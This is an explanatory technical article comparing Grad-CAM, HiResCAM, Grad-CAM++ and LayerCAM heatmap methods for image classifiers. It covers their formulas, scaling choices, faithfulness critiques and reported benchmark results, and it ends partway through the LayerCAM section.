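# Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and EigenCAM: how three heatmap methods for image classifiers highlight different regions

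## How a classifier's internal activations become a heatmap

Class activation mapping (CAM) methods turn an image classifier's internal activations into a heatmap over the input image. The hot areas mark the parts of the image that contribute most to a class such as "dog" or "elephant". People use these maps to check what a model's predictions are based on, in fields such as medical imaging and industrial inspection. The first CAM method appeared in 2015. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) applied fairly strict inclusion rules and still found 57 papers that propose, refine or analyse such maps.

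Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and EigenCAM all start from a network's internal activations but apply different arithmetic to them, so the same model and photograph can yield a broad blob, a finer outline or several separate patches. The three methods still share most of their procedure, and some of what people see in a heatmap comes from the shared steps.

### Feature maps, class scores and gradients

These classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights, often 3×3. The layer slides each filter over its input, and at every position it multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers called a feature map (or channel), with high values where the input resembles the filter's pattern. Each number is called an activation. A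 function called ReLU then usually replaces negative activations with zero. The next layer takes all the feature maps as its input, so deeper filters respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Near the end of the network, some filters respond to things like dog faces or fur.

This depth reduces spatial detail. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, halves the grid five times, so an image 224 pixels wide shrinks to 112 cells, then 56, 28, 14 and 7. Its last stack has 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The older VGG network has a 14 by 14 grid at its last convolutional layer. *CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024) got a grid of the same size from a ResNet-50 by using larger, 448-pixel images. With the usual 224-pixel input, each cell of ResNet-50's final grid corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and a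 heatmap built from that grid contains only 49 values, however smooth it looks on screen.

The target layer is the layer that supplies the feature maps for a heatmap. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual reason for not choosing an earlier, finer layer. Deeper layers capture higher-level content, but any fully connected layers after the convolutions discard position, so the last convolutional layers should offer the best compromise between high-level content and spatial information.

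The network computes a score, or logit, for each class from the last stack of feature maps. A final function, softmax, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all of them does not change the probabilities. The later methods also need the gradient, which is how much a class score changes relative to a small change in one activation. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.03, the gradient is 3. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the activations in a layer.

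### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that in one type of network a heatmap is already present in the calculation of the class score. These networks end in global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by the mean of its values, followed by a single linear layer. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. The class score is then a weighted sum of averages:

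$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

Both operations are sums, so their order makes no difference. Doing the sum over channels first gives

$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. It has one value per cell, and the class score is exactly the mean of those values. In a 7 by 7 grid, a cell with the value 6 adds 6/49 to the score, and a cell with a negative value lowers it. Zhou and colleagues left out the factor $1/Z$, which doesn't change the picture, and set the linear layer's constant term to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the two layers can also be swapped in the network itself. The linear layer becomes a convolution with 1 by 1 filters, the predictions stay the same, and the network produces a 7 by 7 map for each of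 the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

Each class has its own weights, so each class gets its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Methods that produce a separate map for each class are called class-discriminative.

The derivation works only because everything after the feature maps is linear. VGG, for example, has three fully connected layers there, with nonlinear functions in between, so no single weight $w^c_k$ links a feature map to a class. To apply their method to such networks, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers with a convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, followed by global average pooling and one linear layer, and then retrain the networks on 1.3 million images. They reported that this usually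 lowered classification performance by 1 to 2 percent. The drop was somewhat larger when only the network's first guess counted, with the error rate rising from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. AlexNet's error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers brought it back down to 44.9%.

Zhou and colleagues also removed some of GoogLeNet's later convolutional layers, which enlarged the final grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The rebuilt network classified slightly worse than the original but located objects better. Its localisation error, the share of images for which none of its five best guesses had both the right class and an acceptable box, was 43.0%, compared with 49.3% for the original. The researchers credit the finer grid, which is plausible, although the two networks differed in other ways too. The averaging also seems to help. Every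 part of the object that the network misses lowers the average, so training rewards a response to the whole object, whereas maximum pooling needs only one strongly responding cell in each feature map. A version with maximum pooling classified about equally well but had a localisation error of 45.3%.

Many later networks, including ResNet-50, already end with the required layers and need no rebuilding. The original method is of little use for networks that lack these layers, or for tasks such as captioning, where the output is not a class score.

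### The general formula

What carries over to other networks is the form of the calculation. Eshghi and colleagues write the common pattern as a weighted sum of feature maps, usually followed by a ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right)$$

Here $\alpha^c_k$ is the importance of feature map $k$ for class $c$. In the original CAM, it is the classifier's weight $w^c_k$. Later methods differ mainly in how they compute $\alpha$. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map. Other methods don't use gradients. Ablation-CAM, for example, sets a feature map to zero and measures how far the class score drops.

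LayerCAM and EigenCAM each change the formula slightly. The table of methods in pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction*, the guide to a popular open-source library, describes LayerCAM as weighting the activations spatially by positive gradients, so $\alpha$ needs a row and a column index as well as a channel index. EigenCAM uses the first principal component of the activations. That still gives one weight per channel, but the weights come from the feature maps alone, so the superscript $c$ drops out and the map is the same for every class.

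The other choice is the target layer. *CAManim* (2023), a paper about animating a network's maps from its first layer to its last, adds a layer index to the feature maps in the formula to make this choice explicit. For ResNet-50, the library's guide suggests the last block. The library also accepts a list of layers and averages their maps. Two heatmaps labeled with the same method may therefore come from different layers, and one may have a much finer grid.

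The final ReLU sets the map's negative cells to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues apply it because they want only the features with a positive influence on the class, and negative cells probably belong to other categories in the image. They report that without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well. These reasons concern how good the maps of objects look. In the original CAM, negative cells contribute to the class score like any others, so a viewer who never sees them cannot know that part of the image counted against the prediction. Mucsányi and colleagues also find the step puzzling, because the scaling that usually follows drops the negative values anyway.

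### From a grid of numbers to a coloured picture

To lay a 7 by 7 grid with values of arbitrary size over a photograph, one usually clips the negative values to zero, scales the rest to the range from 0 to 1, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The numbers are then translated into colours, typically from blue for low to red for high.

Scaling comes in two versions. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, set them side by side. One clips the negatives and divides by the maximum. The other, min–max scaling, subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. Three invented maps with three cells each are enough to see what these operations do:

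| Map before scaling | Clipped, divided by the maximum | Min–max scaled |
|---|---|---|
| −4, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

In the first map, one cell counts against the class and another counts for it. In the second, all three cells support the class strongly and almost equally, and in the third they barely support it. Min–max scaling makes the three maps identical. Dividing by the maximum distinguishes the first map from the other two, but not the second from the third, where the evidence is a hundred times weaker. Any map with at least one positive cell will contain a spot of full red.

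A heatmap scaled by its own maximum does not show how high the class score was. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), a code example for the Keras deep-learning library, runs a classifier on two photographs. The elephant in the first gets a class score of 9.86. In the second, which contains a dog and a cat, the top classes are "chow" at 4.61 and "Egyptian cat" at 4.38. The code divides each heatmap by its own maximum, so all of them peak at the same red. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the same problem with two similar dog breeds, the Siberian husky and the Alaskan malamute. The scaled maps for the two classes had similar values in similar places, and subtracting one from the other did not help explain why the husky scored higher. They note that dividing all the maps by one shared maximum would make them comparable, but the values would still be relative and would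 not show how much each region contributed to the final probability.

Kim and colleagues add a more formal objection. Adding 4 to every cell of every class's map raises all class scores by 4, which softmax cancels, so the classifier's predictions don't change. Yet the first map in the table becomes 0, 4, 8, and dividing by the maximum now gives 0, 0.5, 1 instead of 0, 0, 1. Min–max scaling avoids this problem but has others, as the table shows. Both scaling methods are also sensitive to outliers. If one cell is far above the rest, all the others appear a uniform blue.

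Bilinear interpolation, a common way to enlarge the grid, gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. The soft contours of a typical heatmap therefore come from the interpolation and carry no information about the network. Laying the enlarged grid over the photograph also assumes that each cell describes the pixels directly beneath it, although a cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence its value, is much larger than the block it covers. Training constrains only the sum over all cells, so nothing forces a given cell to reflect only its own patch. Mucsányi and colleagues write that this step has no theoretical justification, and that one can construct images where the map misses the decisive pixel altogether. They consider those cases rather artificial and acknowledge that the enlarged maps do fairly well in tests. They are more doubtful about vision transformers,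 where a position deep in the network is even more loosely connected to the same position in the image.

Software packages also differ in the details. The toolbox aitlas, whose code builds on pytorch-grad-cam, clips the values, applies min–max scaling and then enlarges the grid. The Keras example colours the small grid before enlarging it, so a pixel between a blue cell and a red one can come out purple, which corresponds to no value on the scale. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, by default maps the minimum to 1 and the maximum to 0, so low numbers mark the important areas. Someone comparing heatmaps from two tools should probably check these settings before concluding anything about the models.

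### Where the object is and what the model used

People use the heatmap to find the object in the image, which is called localisation, and to learn which parts of the image the model used for its prediction. They often treat these two purposes as one. A heatmap is faithful if it correctly shows the parts the model used.

Zhou and colleagues based their tests on localisation. They kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected region and compared it with a box drawn by a person. This is a sensible way to test how well a tool finds objects, but it doesn't test whether a map explains the model's decision, because it uses only the image, the label and the heatmap. Suppose a classifier recognises cars by the road, because most cars in its training photographs were on roads. A faithful map would highlight the road and fail the test, while a map that outlined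 the car would pass and hide the fault that someone might most want to find. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the method with the lower localisation score may well give the better explanation. They suspect confirmation bias in much of the early literature, where a map counted as good if it matched what a person would have looked at.

The two aims can also require different heatmaps when the model works well. Kim and colleagues consider pairs of bird species that differ only in, for example, the head and the wing. A map of what separates one species from the other should highlight only those two parts, whereas a localisation test rewards covering the whole bird. In the original CAM paper, the maps for "hen" and "briard", a breed of dog, also highlighted mainly the animal's head.

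It is much easier to measure how well a heatmap locates an object than how accurately it explains a network's prediction, because people can draw boxes around objects but have no similar reference for the correct explanation. If a heatmap highlights the road under a car, for example, the heatmap alone can't show whether the model wrongly learned to rely on the road or the method produced an inaccurate map.

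## Grad-CAM: one weight per feature map from averaged gradients

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) extends class activation maps to networks that do not end in pooling and a single linear layer. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the missing classifier weights with averaged gradients, so an existing network does not have to be rebuilt or retrained.

### From one class score to a map

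First, a forward pass produces the target layer's feature maps and the class scores. The user then picks a class, such as "tiger cat". The backward pass starts with a gradient of 1 for that class score and 0 for all the others, and runs back to the target layer, where it yields one gradient for each activation. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, so it has just over 100,000 gradients.

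Grad-CAM averages the 196 gradients of each feature map into a single weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

If every cell of feature map $k$ increases by the same small amount, the class score changes by roughly that amount times $Z\alpha^c_k$. More of the feature map's pattern would therefore raise the score if the weight is positive and lower it if the weight is negative. The estimate holds only for small changes around the current activations, because the later layers are usually nonlinear.

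Grad-CAM then substitutes these weights into the general formula, $L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right)$, which gives a map on the same grid as the target layer.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested their choice of the last convolutional layer by computing maps at other layers. In both AlexNet and VGG-16, the maps for "tiger cat" located the cat progressively less well at shallower layers. They explain that filters in shallow layers cover only a small part of the image and respond to local features, which matter mainly to the layers that follow. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most adjacent layers but changed more where the dimensions of the feature maps changed.

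Removing the final ReLU raised the localisation error for the network's first guess from 59.65% to 74.98%. Such a large increase is surprising because the test keeps only pixels above 15% of the map's maximum, which should exclude negative pixels anyway. The likely cause is min–max scaling, which can raise a value of 0 well above the threshold. If so, the comparison mostly reflects scaling and gives little reason to think negative evidence is unimportant.

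The averaging mattered much less for localisation. Using the maximum gradient of each feature map instead gave an error of 59.96%, almost the same as the average. Taking absolute values before averaging lowered the error to 58.19%, although Selvaraju and colleagues thought the maps looked slightly worse. They note that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so this test can't fully show whether a map separates classes.

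Grad-CAM can start from any output with a gradient, not just a class score. The output can be a caption or an answer to a question about the image. For the question "What color is the firehydrant?", the map for "red" covered the red lower part of the hydrant and the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap. Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a map of the regions that lower the score for the chosen class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, removing the regions highlighted in this map for "cat" would make the network more confident of "cat".

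### The same map as CAM when the network ends in pooling

For a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the original class activation map. In such a network, the class score is the sum of the feature maps' means, each multiplied by its classifier weight $w^c_k$. Raising one activation in feature map $k$ by a small amount raises the mean by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the score by $w^c_k/Z$ of it. The gradient is therefore $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell, wherever the cell lies and whatever its value. In ResNet-50, with its 49 cells, a classifier weight of 0.98 gives 49 gradients of 0.02. Averaging equal numbers changes nothing, so

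$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

Each Grad-CAM weight is the corresponding CAM weight divided by the same constant, which cancels when the map is scaled. This is why Selvaraju and colleagues call Grad-CAM a generalisation of CAM. The gradient average has an exact meaning in these networks but is an approximation in others.

### The early results

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation on the ImageNet validation images by drawing a box around the largest region above the 15% threshold. For the first guess, Grad-CAM had an error of 56.51% on an unmodified VGG-16, compared with 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt VGG-16 and 61.12% for an older method based on the gradients of individual pixels. With five guesses allowed, CAM had the lower error, at 45.14% against Grad-CAM's 46.41%.

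These errors include both wrong classes and bad boxes, since a box counts only if the class is right. The network rebuilt for CAM misclassified 33.40% of the images on its first guess, compared with 30.38% for the original network used with Grad-CAM. Among the images that each network classified correctly, Grad-CAM's box was acceptable for about 62% and CAM's for about 64%. Grad-CAM's small lead therefore came from the better classifier rather than better boxes. This is still a practical advantage, because Grad-CAM lets users keep the original network.

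In a second test, of faithfulness, the researchers covered one patch of an image at a time and recorded how much the class score changed. They then compared the ranking of locations in this occlusion map with the ranking in the heatmap, using 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, so both methods agreed only weakly with the occlusion maps. Occlusion is an imperfect reference because the maps vary with the size of the mask. Selvaraju and colleagues tried masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels gave a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness.

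### Why the highlighted region is broad and rounded

Part of the reason is the coarse grid, which interpolation then smooths. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, the model missed some bicycles. They suggest that the 14 by 14 grid was too coarse for such thin objects.

A coarse grid can make Grad-CAM miss small targets. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on brain scans with three types of tumour and explained its predictions using a layer with an 8 by 8 grid. Pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.9 of a cell. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of these scans, and none of the seven other existing methods tested on the same grid exceeded 12.3%. After bilinear enlargement, the hottest point always lies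 at the centre of a cell, and a tumour smaller than a cell can lie between two centres. The researchers estimate that a target should span about two cells in each direction, or four in all. Size is not the only factor, because gliomas and meningiomas covered similar areas, 2.5 and 3.0 cells, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside them in 9.4% and 46.9% of scans respectively.

The single weight is the other part of the reason. Multiplying a feature map by one number can change its strength or reverse its signs, but not change its spatial pattern. Suppose a filter responds to fur, and the later layers use this response mainly around a dog's head. The gradients are then high near the head and low along the back. Grad-CAM replaces them with their average, so fur on the back gets the same weight as fur on the head. Adding up hundreds of feature maps weighted this way tends to highlight more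 of the object than the later layers used.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe the averaging as a projection. The gradients of one feature map form a vector with one entry per cell, and averaging projects this vector onto a fixed direction in which all entries are equal. This discards all information about how the gradient varies across the map. The loss may be small for an object that fills the frame, but for a small lesion, the many low gradients around it dilute the few high ones.

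Because Grad-CAM maps lack detail, Selvaraju and colleagues proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation. The product can show a tiger cat's stripes. However, this detail may come more from the image than from the classifier, and such maps still look convincing after the network's weights are randomised.

### The HiResCAM objection

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, argue that the averaging can do worse than blur a map, because it can highlight places that did not raise the class score at all. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

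$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k \right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication cell by cell. An invented case with one feature map and two cells shows the difference:

| | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| HiResCAM, before the ReLU | 12 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM, with an average gradient of 1 | 4 | 2 |

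If the rest of the network is one linear layer without a constant term, the class score is 12 − 2 = 10, with the left cell adding 12 and the right cell subtracting 2. HiResCAM's ReLU sets the right cell to zero, while Grad-CAM colours it half as strongly as the left one.

The proof covers any network in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, so the class score is

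$$S^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_{k,ij} A^k_{ij}$$

where $b^c$ is a constant. The gradient for an activation is simply its weight, $w^c_{k,ij}$. Before the ReLU, each HiResCAM cell therefore equals the inner sum, which is exactly what that location adds to the score, and all the cells plus the constant add up to the score. A cell is positive only if its activations raised the score compared with activations of zero. Grad-CAM replaces the weights $w^c_{k,ij}$ of each feature map with their mean, so its cells no longer add up to the score, and some can have the wrong sign.

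This proof doesn't cover HiResCAM either if the network has two or more fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin know of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every architecture and layer. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing a network to which the proof applies.

To measure the difference in practice, they trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that ended in one fully connected layer without pooling, using PASCAL VOC 2012. The distance between a Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged, by class, from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for all 20 classes, because the proof shows that its map is identical to the true contributions. The experiment therefore measures how far Grad-CAM departs from the true contributions, but doesn't independently test HiResCAM.

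Grad-CAM outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM. The researchers measured intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area they cover. They chose the best threshold for each method, class and network. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM averaged 31.8% and HiResCAM averaged 29.1%. On the DenseNet, the averages were 29.4% and 28.9%, respectively.

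They also asked 42 crowd workers to compare 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet, with five workers judging each pair without being told which method had made which map. In 16 of the 20 classes, the workers more often called the Grad-CAM region bigger. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM in 71% of answers and HiResCAM in 14%, but for potted plants they chose Grad-CAM in only 22% and HiResCAM in 68%. They more often called Grad-CAM's region the smoother or rounder one in all 20 classes, and the one focused on the named object in 18. People may well prefer the map that is less accurate about the network, because its extra area tends to lie on the object, where they expect the evidence to be.

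In medical images, the extra area can be misleading. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network had predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the chest wall. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens. But a doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map could mistakenly conclude that the network had learned to rely on the wrong organ.

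### A network that cannot use part of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) independently tested the objection by building a version of VGG-16 in which part of the image could not affect the class scores. They permanently set to zero all the weights between the lower nine rows of its last 14 by 14 grid and the next layer, which removed the influence of the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image. The network's first guess was still right for 66.5% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% without this change.

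The researchers then made two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the blocked part. They divided the magnitude of the heatmap in the blocked part (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the magnitude of the whole map. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other. A uniform map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM put most of its heat elsewhere. The correct score was zero, which only HiResCAM achieved.

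Grad-CAM's error comes from the averaging. A filter that responds to the upper animal also responds to the lower one. The gradients are zero in the blocked rows, but Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by one averaged gradient, so the response to the lower animal also enters the heatmap. HiResCAM instead multiplies that response by the gradient at the same position, which is zero.

HiResCAM made the opposite error and failed to highlight more than a third of the image that could influence the prediction. Its maps were empty over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image could not affect the network's output. Because receptive fields overlap, the activations in the upper rows of the grid also depend on pixels further down. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to the cells of the target layer, not to the pixels beneath them.

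### Where the two maps coincide

The objection does not apply at the last layer of a network that ends in pooling. There the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell, so multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives the same result as multiplying it by the average. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore all produce the same map. Draelos and Carin prove this, name ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples, and left the pooling layer out of their test networks for this reason. Grad-CAM applied to the last block of a standard ResNet-50 thus gives the HiResCAM map, with the same guarantee.

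The target layer has to feed the pooling directly, however. At an earlier layer of the same ResNet, the gradients vary from cell to cell and the maps differ. Even a single nonlinear function between the target layer and the pooling is enough. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used EfficientNets, which also end in pooling, but they took the output of the last convolution before its activation function. Their results for Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and a third method, Grad-CAM++, therefore differ:

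| Test | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans: lift | 1.65 | 2.02 | 1.76 |
| Brain scans: hottest point inside the tumour | 19.9% | 25.4% | 23.6% |
| Brain scans: IoU | 11.8% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| VOC 2012: lift | 1.53 | 1.63 | 1.40 |
| VOC 2012: hottest point inside the object's box | 89.0% | 91.4% | 88.2% |
| VOC 2012: IoU | 37.8% | 34.8% | 42.8% |

Lift is the share of the map's heat that falls inside the target, divided by the target's share of the image. A uniform map has a lift of 1. HiResCAM concentrated more heat on the target than Grad-CAM in both collections. Grad-CAM scored higher only on IoU for VOC 2012. The marked boxes there covered 44% of the image on average, and a broad map fills more of a large box. Draelos and Carin's IoU results are consistent with this.

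Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also tried a compromise between the two methods. They used singular value decomposition to extract the strongest spatial patterns from the gradients of all channels together, and discarded the rest. At the same layer, this raised the lift to 2.19 on the brain scans and 1.72 on VOC 2012. They prove that even the single strongest pattern approximates the gradients at least as well as Grad-CAM's flat pattern does. But the strongest pattern held only 30–35% of the gradients' energy (the sum of their squares). HiResCAM, which keeps all the energy, reproduces small changes in the class score more accurately but located the targets less well.

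### Grad-CAM++ and several objects of one class

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar et al., 2018) addresses photographs that contain several objects, such as three dogs. Each dog may activate a different feature map, and the largest dog in the image can dominate the heatmap. In the paper's example, three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to areas of 15, 4 and 2 cells. Activation and gradient are both 1 in those areas and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and after scaling, the smallest area is only 13% as bright as the largest.

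Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right)$$

The coefficients $a^{kc}_{ij}$ are meant to make up for differences in area. Their general formula contains second and third derivatives, but in the usual case it can be computed from the ordinary gradients alone. The result is still one weight per feature map.

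In the original tests on VGG-16, the researchers multiplied each image by its heatmap and ran the network again. On ImageNet, the network's confidence fell by an average of 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. On VOC 2012, with a threshold of 0.25, the heatmaps' overlap with the objects' boxes was 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.28 for Grad-CAM.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found a simpler reason for the improvement. The formula that most software uses for the coefficients amounts to

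$$a^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \sum_{m,n} A^k_{mn}}$$

The second term in the denominator is usually small, so nearly all the coefficients are close to one half. For one sample image in VGG-16, most lay between 0.48 and 0.53. Scaling removes a constant factor of one half, which leaves Grad-CAM without the negative gradients. This simplified Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ performed almost equally on 4,219 images. The network's output for the masked images was 1.16 times as high with the simplified version as with the original Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM++ raised it by only another factor of 1.06. Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. The formula becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, and they saw coefficients as extreme as −1.4 million.

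At the last layer of a pooling network, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, whether or not the cell has a response. Removing negative gradients there therefore drops every feature map that counts against the class, and the original argument about small areas doesn't apply.

Later tests have not confirmed that Grad-CAM++ is generally better than Grad-CAM. In the partly blocked VGG, Grad-CAM++ put more heat than Grad-CAM into the unusable region (28.8% and 28.5% on the two sets). For a small network that recognises plant diseases, *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports an average confidence drop, where lower is better, of 61.6% for Grad-CAM++ and 41.5% for Grad-CAM. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports drops of 97.4% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% for Grad-CAM on a sign-language classifier. The Grad-CAM++ maps there were tight around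 the fingers, while Grad-CAM's covered the whole hand and a little more. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found that Grad-CAM++ covered more of the object on VGG-16, so the difference in breadth seems to depend on the network. The confidence drop also favours broad maps, since a map at full strength everywhere would leave the image unchanged and cause no drop.

### Gradient saturation

Grad-CAM relies on the gradient, which is the slope of the class score at the current activations. This slope can be zero even when a feature matters. Suppose a later part of the network has an output that rises from zero as an activation increases from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero because a small change has no effect, yet removing the feature would reduce the output to zero. This effect, called gradient saturation, can make Grad-CAM give a low weight to a feature map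 on which the prediction depends.

Softmax is another source of flat slopes. Selvaraju and colleagues use the class score before softmax, but Lerma and Lucas found software that uses the probability after it. With two classes and a probability $p$ for the first, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p(1-p)\left( \frac{\partial S^1}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{\partial S^2}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right)$$

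The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when both classes are equally likely and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. It is the same for every cell, so the scaling cancels it. The difference in brackets does change the map, which now shows what favours the first class over the second and leaves out evidence that supports both equally.

At the last layer of a pooling network, the class score before softmax is a linear function of the activations, so its slope is the same everywhere and saturation cannot occur. Saturation arises at earlier layers and in networks like VGG, which have nonlinear functions after the target layer.

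One fix is Integrated Grad-CAM, which, according to Eshghi and colleagues, combines gradients from a series of points along a path instead of relying on the gradient at one point. This requires extra gradient calculations, and the result depends on the choice of path. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It masks the image with each feature map in turn, runs the network again, and uses the resulting class score to set that map's weight. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, finds Score-CAM more faithful than most other CAM methods, although the results varied between networks, and suggests that this may be mainly because it avoids problems such as saturation. Score-CAM needs one run of the network per feature map and was about eight times slower than the gradient-based methods in Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' tests. It also still gives each feature map a single weight.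 In the partly blocked VGG, it scored 19.9% and 18.5% for heat in the region that the network could not use, only slightly less than Grad-CAM.

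## LayerCAM: positive gradients at each location, combined across layers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues introduced LayerCAM in 2021 to get reliable maps from a network's earlier, finer layers as well as its deep ones. The final convolutional layer has a small grid that gives only a rough position for an object, which is a problem for tasks that need the object's outline. With maps from several depths, deep layers could supply the position and shallow layers the detail.

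LayerCAM refers to both a way of weighting the activations within one layer and a way of merging the maps of several layers. Each can be used without the other, and common software often does only the weighting.

### Why an averaged weight fails in shallow layers

VGG-16 has five stages of convolutions, whose grids shrink from 224 by 224 cells to 14 by 14. Each cell covers one pixel in the first stage and a block of 16 by 16 pixels in the last. The early grids are finer, but their filters respond to simple features such as edges, which occur all over an image. A filter for vertical edges responds to both a bird's leg and the fence behind the bird. Grad-CAM multiplies both responses by the same averaged gradient, so the fence comes out as bright as the leg. The problem is smaller in deep layers, because a filter for bird heads responds only weakly to a fence.

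The average also becomes less informative. In the first stage, it covers 50,176 gradients per feature map, and positive gradients at the leg can cancel negative ones elsewhere. The resulting weight may be close to zero even if the later layers depend on the edge of the leg.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, measured the effect on PASCAL VOC 2012. They trained a VGG-16 with image labels only, computed a Grad-CAM map at each stage, and separated bright from dark pixels with an automatic threshold. They compared the bright region with outlines drawn by people. The mean IoU over all classes was 10.1%, 10.9%, 11.7%, 14.0% and 25.3% for stages one to five. Adding up the maps of all five stages gave 21.6%, worse than the last stage alone.

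### Weighting each activation by its own gradient

LayerCAM needs the same forward and backward pass as Grad-CAM, but it does not average the gradients. At each cell of each feature map, it keeps the gradient if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. It multiplies the activation by the result and adds up the channels:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right) A^k_{ij} \right)$$

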